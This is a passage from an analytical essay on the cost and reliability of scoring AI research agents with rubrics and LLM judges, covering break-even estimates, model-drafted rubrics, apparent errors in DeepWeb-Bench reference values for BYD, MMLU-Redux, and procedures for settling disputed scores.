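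Longer reasoning also costs more. GPT-5 cost $11.58 at low reasoning effort and $30.34 at high effort, but scored almost the same on that measure (76.3 and 76.0). All of these judges are much cheaper than human graders. Dev and colleagues found that an LLM with a single rubric matched or beat non-expert graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

### One cell need not mean one model call

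Scoring each criterion in a separate call is expensive mainly because the judge rereads the report each time. The ResearchRubrics prompt, for instance, contains the whole report and one criterion. Reports from Google's agent averaged about 12,150 tokens in that study, so the judge reads more than 300,000 tokens to mark one report on 26 criteria.

The table shows the estimated cost of judging one such report with GPT-5, one of the judges Sharma and colleagues used. The estimates assume 13,000 input tokens per call, 500 output tokens per verdict, and prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, roughly the prices implied by the 2025 costs in ProfBench.

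| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 13,000 | 500 | $0.02 |
| 26 criteria in one call | 14,000 | 13,000 | $0.15 |
| 26 criteria in separate calls, with caching | 338,000 | 13,000 | $0.19 |
| 26 criteria in separate calls, without caching | 338,000 | 13,000 | $0.55 |

Batching all the criteria into one call saves almost three quarters of the cost. Caching saves nearly as much. The model provider stores its processing of the opening that the prompts share and charges less to reuse it in later calls, here a tenth of the normal price. This works for ResearchRubrics because its prompt puts the report before the criterion. Caching also keeps each criterion in its own call, which matters for material like the coding records in RuVerBench, where batching made judges less accurate.

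With a structured table, a grader can receive one cell and its reference record without the other 63 cells, so even separate calls needn't involve much rereading. The average answer in DeepWeb-Bench ranged from about 12,700 to 32,900 characters depending on the model, or roughly 200 to 500 characters per cell. The grader could also mark a column at a time, as the WideSearch judge does, which would take eight calls per table and about 7,000 for the whole benchmark instead of 55,936. Code could compare the numbers without any calls, leaving the model to assess the derivations.

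Merging criteria can also save money. PaperBench's rubrics are trees in which broad requirements divide into narrower ones. Starace and colleagues tried collapsing the lower branches, so that the judge gave each group of requirements one holistic score between 0 and 1 instead of judging each requirement separately. On one submission, this cut the cost to a tenth and changed the total score only slightly, but they also saw cases where it worked badly.

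They also cut costs by dropping the criteria about running the code and matching the paper's results, which brought grading down to about $10 per submission. But this shorter version measures something different, and o1's scores on it correlated only weakly (0.48) with its scores on the full version.

### When a rubric pays for itself

We can use these figures to estimate the break-even point for one ResearchRubrics-style task. The hours for upkeep, checking and expert judgement are assumptions, and the hourly rate comes from PaperBench.

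| Term | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing (W) | 28 hours at $100 | $2,800 |
| Upkeep (U) | 4 hours a year | $400 a year |
| Judge (j) | 26 separate calls, no caching | $0.55 per report |
| Checking (c) | An expert regrades one report in ten, taking 2 hours | $20 per report |
| Expert judgement (e) | One expert reads each report for an hour | $100 per report |

Checking takes longer than an overall judgement because the expert has to work through the whole rubric. In JudgmentBench, lawyers took more than twice as long to score one answer with a rubric as to compare two. Over one year, the break-even point is

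n = (2,800 + 400) / (100 − 0.55 − 20) = 40.3

so the rubric becomes cheaper with the 41st report. That could mean 41 agents tested once each, or 14 agents tested three times each. The result depends much more on people's time than on the price of the model:

| Change to the assumptions | Reports needed |
|---|---|
| None | 41 |
| The judge costs ten times as much | 43 |
| The expert needs only half an hour per report | 109 |
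| Three experts judge each report | 12 |
| An expert regrades every report with the rubric | never cheaper |

The payback time also depends on how quickly reports arrive, because upkeep continues whether or not anyone uses the task. With 20 reports a year, the rubric takes about 2.4 years to pay for itself. If upkeep rose to 16 hours a year, it would cost $1,600, more than the $1,589 a year that the rubric saves, and the rubric would never pay for itself. Stored references are therefore a poor investment for rarely used tasks about fast-changing facts.

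Sharma and colleagues tested three agents, far too few to recover the cost of their rubrics under these assumptions. A public benchmark can still be worth the expense because other researchers reuse it. A company that wants to compare three agents on one question it won't ask again would do better to pay an expert to read the reports.

A rubric also makes it cheaper to change the standard later. If a criterion is corrected after 41 reports have been graded, the judge can regrade them all for about $23, whereas having an expert reread them would cost $4,100.

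An LLM judge that gives one overall verdict costs about two cents per report and needs no rubric, so with the same amount of human checking it is always cheaper than scoring with a rubric. A rubric is therefore justified over this judge only if it offers more accurate scores, more useful detail or easier checking.

### Letting a model draft the rubric

The writing takes the most work in this example, and a language model can do much of it. In *DuMateBench*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model to draft rubrics for 200 tasks based on real requests to an AI agent, such as producing documents, spreadsheets and code. The model drafts each rubric from the task's instructions, reference material and a list of basic checks before anyone scores an agent's output. People then review the draft for clarity and coverage, and check that a judge could assess each criterion. The rubric is then frozen,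 and all 20 combinations of agent and model are scored against the same one.

The result is 2,308 criteria, nearly as many as in ResearchRubrics. The benchmark also has 1,257 checks that a program applies without a judge, and a model drafted these as well. Most test something simple, such as whether a file exists, opens correctly or contains the required text. Together, the 1,257 checks make up 30% of the score and cost almost nothing to run.

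If reviewing a drafted criterion took ten minutes, 26 criteria would take 4.3 hours and cost about $430, compared with $2,800 for the expert-written version. The break-even point would fall from 41 reports to 11.

It is less clear whether the cheaper rubric is as good. Sharma and colleagues had their experts write every criterion themselves because people who review a model's draft may anchor on it and overlook what it leaves out. Agreement dropped when a model expanded the experts' criteria, but that doesn't settle the question, because the model was rewriting criteria that experts had already refined, and nobody reviewed the new versions.

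Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 could not write a reliable PaperBench rubric from start to finish, and that people had difficulty reviewing such complex drafts. Those models are old, and a rubric with 12 criteria is much easier to review than one with 400. A fair test would have experts and a model write separate rubrics for the same tasks, then compare how well each set of rubrics ranks reports of known quality.

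A frozen rubric only has to be written once, but finding any mistakes that the reviewers missed takes extra work. RubricCraft, for example, needs several models to attempt each task.

### Producing a score and checking it

An overall verdict can cost far more to check than to produce. The one in the example costs two cents, but someone who doubts it has to read the report. Reports from Google's agent averaged about 7,500 words, which takes half an hour to read at 250 words a minute, before checking any facts. If the whole check takes an hour, it costs $100, or 5,000 times as much as the verdict.

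Someone checking a cell can go straight to one figure, its derivation and its sources. If this takes ten minutes, it costs about $17. The benchmark's makers have already paid to find the sources, which saves work for everyone who checks the cell later. With a similar aim, Starace and colleagues divided each of their criteria until an expert who knew the paper could check it in under 15 minutes.

At ten minutes per cell, checking all 64 cells of a DeepWeb-Bench table would take nearly 11 hours and cost more than $1,000, so benchmark makers check samples. Two people rescored 200 cells for Xie and colleagues, or 0.4% of the total. That is enough to estimate how often the grader errs, but not to tell whether most individual cells were scored correctly.

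Some of this work is reusable. Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand to test their judges, and the same grades can test future judges. At their estimate of 12 hours per paper, the grading comes to 60 hours, or $6,000.

Judges can also make their verdicts easier to check by explaining them. In ProfBench, judges that don't reason answer only yes or no, which keeps the cost down but leaves no explanation to check. The ResearchRubrics prompt requires an explanation, quotations from the report and a list of what is missing. In the example above, that longer output costs 13 cents per report, less than the cost of five seconds of an expert's time at $100 an hour.

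## How a disputed score is settled

Developers whose agents score badly have an obvious reason to challenge the result, and sometimes they will be right. How to settle the dispute depends on what they say went wrong. In the battery comparison, there are three complaints they might make:

- **The judge misapplied the rule.** Agent B wrote Alder's margin as "0.18" and got no credit, although the reference value is 18%.
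- **The reference is wrong.** Cedar has corrected its published margin from 21% to 24%, so agent A's answer of 24% was right.
- **The rule is unreasonable.** Agent B lost four cells out of twelve for a single mistake about the year.

### What a challenger has to show

To show that the judge misapplied a rule, a challenger needs the agent's answer, the reference value and the rule. Under cell scoring, these fit on half a page. Anyone who can follow the rule can settle the dispute, even if they know nothing about batteries, and a program can settle it when the answer is a plain number.

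Under holistic scoring, the rule may be little more than an instruction to rate quality from 0 to 10. A challenger can still point to a plain oversight, such as a judge that criticized a report for missing sources when it cites twenty, or one that received only half of the report. Showing this requires the judge's explanation or a copy of its input. Written anchors help expose large errors, such as an 8 for a report with invented citations under the K-Bench anchors, but nobody can use them to prove that a 5 should have been a 6.

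A complaint about the reference needs evidence from outside the benchmark, such as a company filing that contradicts the stored value. Someone who knows the subject should decide, preferably neither the person who wrote the record nor the developer who would gain from changing it. An LLM judge can't settle the dispute if it is instructed to treat the reference as correct. A holistic judge without a reference relies on its own knowledge, so if it wrongly puts Cedar's margin at 21%, there is no entry to correct. If the judge had a reference report, a challenger can find an error in that report but can't easily tell how much it affected the score.

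Whether a rule is reasonable depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure, so evidence alone can't settle it. A challenger can show that the rule has bad consequences, for instance that DeepWeb-Bench's default rule gives full credit to a range of 0% to 100%. The benchmark's makers then have to decide whether to keep the rule, ideally before they work out which agents would gain from a change. With a holistic judge, the challenger must first infer the rule from many verdicts, for example by showing that the judge gives longer reports higher scores whatever their content. The makers can then change the judge's instructions, but they need to test whether it follows them.

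### A cell whose numbers don't fit together

One cell in DeepWeb-Bench, which asks for BYD's gross profit per vehicle, could prompt all three complaints. Xie and colleagues use it to illustrate how a strong model can find the right figures and then combine them wrongly. The reference value is 38,200 yuan, with a range of 35,000 to 42,000. They say it is derived by multiplying the revenue of BYD's car business (602bn yuan) by that business's gross margin (20.2%), then dividing by passenger-vehicle deliveries (4.27 million).

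In their account, GPT-5.5 found all three figures but applied the margin to the company's total revenue of 777bn yuan, so its answer was 34% below the reference and scored 0.5. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used the car business's revenue and scored 1.

The two calculations are easy to repeat:

602bn × 0.202 / 4.27m = 28,500 yuan

777bn × 0.202 / 4.27m = 36,800 yuan

The supposedly correct calculation comes out 25% below the reference, while the supposedly mistaken one is only 4% below it and inside the stored range. An answer 34% below the reference would be about 25,200 yuan, which GPT-5.5 couldn't have reached just by replacing 602bn with a larger number. The published figures therefore can't all be right, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether the error is in the reference value, the inputs or the description of GPT-5.5's answer.

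BYD's accounts suggest a problem with the inputs. The two figures attributed to the car business match those for the whole company in 2023. For that year, BYD (2024) reported revenue of 602.3bn yuan and gross profit of 121.8bn, a margin of 20.2%. The delivery figure, however, matches 2024, for which BYD's *2024 Annual Results Announcement* (2025) gives sales of 4.27 million vehicles and total revenue of 777.1bn yuan. The stated derivation therefore appears to divide 2023 profit by 2024 deliveries.

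One can redo the calculation with figures from a single year. In 2024, the car business had revenue of 617.4bn yuan. Yicai Global's *BYD Falls Despite Chinese NEV Giant Growing Annual Profit 34%* puts the business's gross margin at 22.3% and passenger vehicle sales at 4.25 million. For 2023, Gasgoo's *BYD scores year-on-year leap in 2023 revenue, profit* gives sales of 3.024 million vehicles.

| Calculation | Yuan per vehicle | Inside the stored range? |
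|---|---|---|
| Inputs as stated: 602bn × 20.2% ÷ 4.27m | 28,500 | no |
| GPT-5.5's calculation as described: 777bn × 20.2% ÷ 4.27m | 36,800 | yes |
| Car business in 2024: 617.4bn × 22.3% ÷ 4.25m | 32,400 | no |
| Whole company in 2023: 121.8bn ÷ 3.024m | 40,300 | yes |

None of these is a perfect replacement for the reference value. The car business's revenue includes related products as well as vehicles, and the 2023 calculation includes profit from phone parts. If the intended year is 2024, 32,400 yuan comes closest to answering the question.

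In its 2024 results, BYD restated its 2023 gross profit as 111.9bn yuan, which lowers that year's margin from 20.2% to 18.6%. Two official filings therefore give different margins for the same year. Both would have the top source grade in DeepWeb-Bench, so a record needs to specify the filing as well as the company and year.

GPT-5.5's correct score depends first on the number it submitted. A challenger should start with the full model outputs for this case, which Xie and colleagues include in their public release. If the answer was 36,800 yuan, it was within 10% of the reference, and the judge misapplied the default rule for precise values by giving it 0.5. If the answer was 25,200 yuan, half credit was correct under the rule, but the developer could still dispute the reference.

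Suppose a reviewer then changed the reference from 38,200 yuan to 32,400. Full credit would require an answer between about 29,200 and 35,600, so answers of 25,200, 36,800 and 38,200 would all earn half. GPT-5.5's developer could thus win the argument about the reference without gaining any marks, while Opus and DeepSeek might lose some.

The rule is also open to a reasonable objection when an agent applies the wrong margin to the wrong revenue but still gets a number within the tolerance. One could argue that the agent deserves full credit because the number is acceptable, or only half because the method is wrong. The default rule checks only the number, so the makers would have to add a condition about the method to give half credit.

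### Checking the tariff cell

In the record for BYD's exposure to the European Union's tariff, the arithmetic is consistent but one input looks wrong. The exposure is given as 7.3%, which is a tariff cost of 1.91bn yuan divided by group earnings before interest and tax (EBIT) of about 26bn.

None of the main profit figures in BYD's 2024 income statement is 26bn yuan. Operating profit was 50.5bn and profit before tax was 49.7bn. Adding 2.1bn of interest expense back to profit before tax gives an EBIT of 51.8bn, about twice the figure in the record. Companies and analysts define EBIT in different ways, so the table also shows two narrower definitions, the last of which excludes other income, investment gains and write-downs.

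| 2024 earnings measure | Billion yuan | Tariff cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| EBIT in the record | 26 | 7.3% |
| Profit before tax plus interest expense | 51.8 | 3.7% |
| The same, less interest income | 49.3 | 3.9% |
| Revenue less production costs, business taxes, and selling, administrative and research expenses | 40.4 | 4.7% |

All three recalculated shares are below the reference range of 6% to 9%. An agent that used BYD's reported profit, kept the other inputs and answered "3% to 5%" would score zero under the range rule if it explained its method, because its answer doesn't overlap the reference range. An agent that made the same mistake as the record could get full marks.

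Some of the other inputs are debatable rather than wrong. The derivation applies the tariff to the average selling price, but customs duty is normally charged on the import value, which is lower. It also assumes that BYD bears the whole cost instead of raising its prices. If the question doesn't specify these assumptions, an agent could reasonably make different ones. Correcting the EBIT figure would not settle the dispute over these assumptions.

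Both cells belong to tasks that passed the audit by Xie and colleagues. The tariff calculation would pass a consistency test, because 1.91 divided by 26 is 7.3%. The per-vehicle calculation should have failed, unless the inputs in the stored record differ from those in the paper.

A stored record therefore makes it possible to find an error but doesn't prevent one, and somebody still has to check. Finding these two errors took only the published derivations, a calculator and the company's accounts, whereas RubricCraft exposed faulty spreadsheets through several models' attempts. The label "consistent" on the tariff record might even discourage a reader from checking, since it suggests that the sources have already been compared.

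### From a complaint to a new version

If a reviewer accepts that a reference is wrong, changing the complainant's score isn't enough. A full correction has four steps:

1. **Revise the record.** The new entry should include the value, the source, the reason for the change and the date, and the makers should keep the old entry so that others can compare the two.
2. **Look for related errors.** If BYD's EBIT is wrong in one cell, other cells in BYD's row may depend on the same figure. If the author of the per-vehicle record mixed two years, the records for the other seven car makers may do so too.
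3. **Rescore every saved answer to the affected cells.** For one DeepWeb-Bench cell, that means up to nine answers, including those that earned full credit before.
4. **Publish a new version.** The makers should recalculate all the totals, give the revised benchmark a version number and keep the earlier results available under the old one.

A complaint about the judge needs only part of this process. The record stays the same, but the makers should check whether the judge made the same mistake with other agents' answers. If they add a new rule, they need to rescore every answer it covers, which could be thousands if it is a default rule.

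The effect of a single correction is small. If one cell moves from 0.5 to 1, the score for a task of 64 cells rises by

0.5 / 64 = 0.0078

or 0.78 percentage points. The benchmark score, which averages 100 tasks, rises by less than 0.01 points. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.53 points, so Opus would need a net gain of about 196 such corrections to catch up. Related errors add up faster. If the same mistake affected a whole column of eight cells, correcting it could change the task score by 6.25 points.

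Corrections can also bias scores even when each one is right, because developers look for the errors that hurt their own agents. Suppose two agents have each lost half a credit on 100 cells because of wrong references, and the two sets of cells don't overlap. If only the first agent's developer investigates, the corrections raise that agent's benchmark score by 0.78 points and leave the other's unchanged. Rescoring every agent on the corrected cells doesn't solve this, because the errors that hurt the second agent are in other cells. The benchmark's makers could reduce this bias by auditing a random sample of cells themselves, or by checking every cell on which several agents agree with each other and disagree with the reference.

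A well-known correction of this kind concerns MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that developers long used to compare language models. Gema, Leang and colleagues rechecked 5,700 of its questions by hand, 100 from each subject, and published the result in 2024 as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked.

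The error categories in MMLU-Redux roughly match two of the complaints above. Some questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, which is an error in the reference. Others were unclear or had several correct answers, so changing the stored letter wouldn't have fixed them. The separate name lets readers tell MMLU-Redux results from those of the original test. But MMLU-Redux covers only part of MMLU, so a score on one can't simply replace a score on the other.

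### A second reader, a panel or more comparisons

Holistic scoring has no record to correct, so people usually respond to a dispute by asking for another opinion. A second reader may notice something the first one missed. But if the first reader gave a 5 and the second gives a 7, the two scores don't show who was right.

When a disputed report is scored a second time, keeping the higher score would reward developers for appealing. Suppose readers' scores for the same report are normally distributed around its true quality, with a standard deviation of one point out of ten. The higher of two independent scores is then about 0.56 points too high on average (1/√π), so a developer who appealed every score would gain more than half a point per report, on average, without improving the agent. Averaging the two scores removes this bias and reduces the standard deviation of the random error from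 1 point to about 0.7.

Public examinations in England face the same problem. Ofqual, the exams regulator, tightened the rules for reviews of GCSE and A-level marking in 2016. A reviewer may now change a mark only if the original examiner could not reasonably have given it. If an essay could reasonably get either 14 or 15 out of 20, a reviewer who would have chosen 15 must leave a 14 unchanged. Ofqual wanted to be fair to students who had not asked for a review. A review can also lower a mark, which makes speculative requests riskier.

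The reviewer sees the original marks and checks them against the mark scheme, without re-marking the paper from scratch. Schools can also ask for a clerical check that the examiner marked every page and that the marks add up. If a school still disagrees after a review, it can appeal to the exam board. After that, it can ask Ofqual to check whether the board followed the proper procedures.

The same standard leads to different results for facts and for essays. If a question has only one correct answer, a wrong mark is plainly an error and the reviewer corrects it. An essay usually has a range of reasonable marks, so most small disagreements don't change the mark. If a benchmark for research agents used this rule, a developer could recover the credit for Alder's margin but probably couldn't get a 5 for the whole report raised to a 6. The rule protects agents whose developers don't complain,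 but it leaves some unlucky scores uncorrected. A benchmark with enough money could avoid that trade-off by having several people read every report from the start.

A panel reduces the effect of one reader's chance errors, as pooling did for the lawyers' preferences in JudgmentBench. The makers of a ranking based on comparisons can also collect more comparisons between the two agents in dispute, though they need many if the agents are close. Estimating a win rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 400 comparisons.

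Adding readers to the panel doesn't help if they all miss the same fault, such as the backlog that agent A invented for Dorn. It would be more useful for a challenger to show the panel that Dorn publishes no such figure. The panel would then have to check one fact against one source, much as a reviewer does in cell scoring, before deciding how much the error matters to the whole report.

### Reviewing every score before publication

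A benchmark's developers can also review its scores without waiting for complaints. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) tested three agents on 70 management-consulting tasks, which produced 210 responses. Each response went through an average of 14.9 yes-or-no checks specific to the task. A former consultant also scored it from 0 to 3 on five criteria, such as data accuracy and sound analysis.

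A second expert, from a separate pool, then reviewed each set of marks and could confirm it, edit it with a one-line reason, or reject it and send it back. Reviewers regraded only part of the work, giving priority to the checks on final answers, output files, citations and the traps that the task writers had planted, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text. They also checked that each cited source existed, supported the claim and was one the agent was allowed to use.

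This arrangement concentrates effort on the parts where a second person can show that a mark is wrong. It is less clear how well it works for the criteria scored from 0 to 3. A reviewer who sees that a colleague gave the analysis a 2 may agree, even if they would have given it a 1 on their own. To measure this effect, the second expert could score a sample of responses without seeing the first marks.

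The review matters a great deal here because of how Asthana and colleagues combine the marks. Half of the score is the percentage of checks passed, and the other half is the average of the five criteria as a percentage of the maximum. If any criterion gets 0, however, the whole score becomes zero. Suppose a response passes 80% of its checks and gets 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0 on the criteria. Its score is zero. If the reviewer changes the 0 to a 1, the criteria average 2.2 and the score becomes

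0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (2.2 / 3) × 100 = 76.7

One reviewer's decision about one criterion can therefore move a task's score by almost 77 points, whereas half a credit in DeepWeb-Bench moves it by 0.78. At least one criterion got a 0 in 41.4% of the responses from Claude Opus 4.6 and in 10.0% of those from OpenAI's o3-deep-research, so drawing the line between 0 and 1 differently could considerably change the gap between the two agents.
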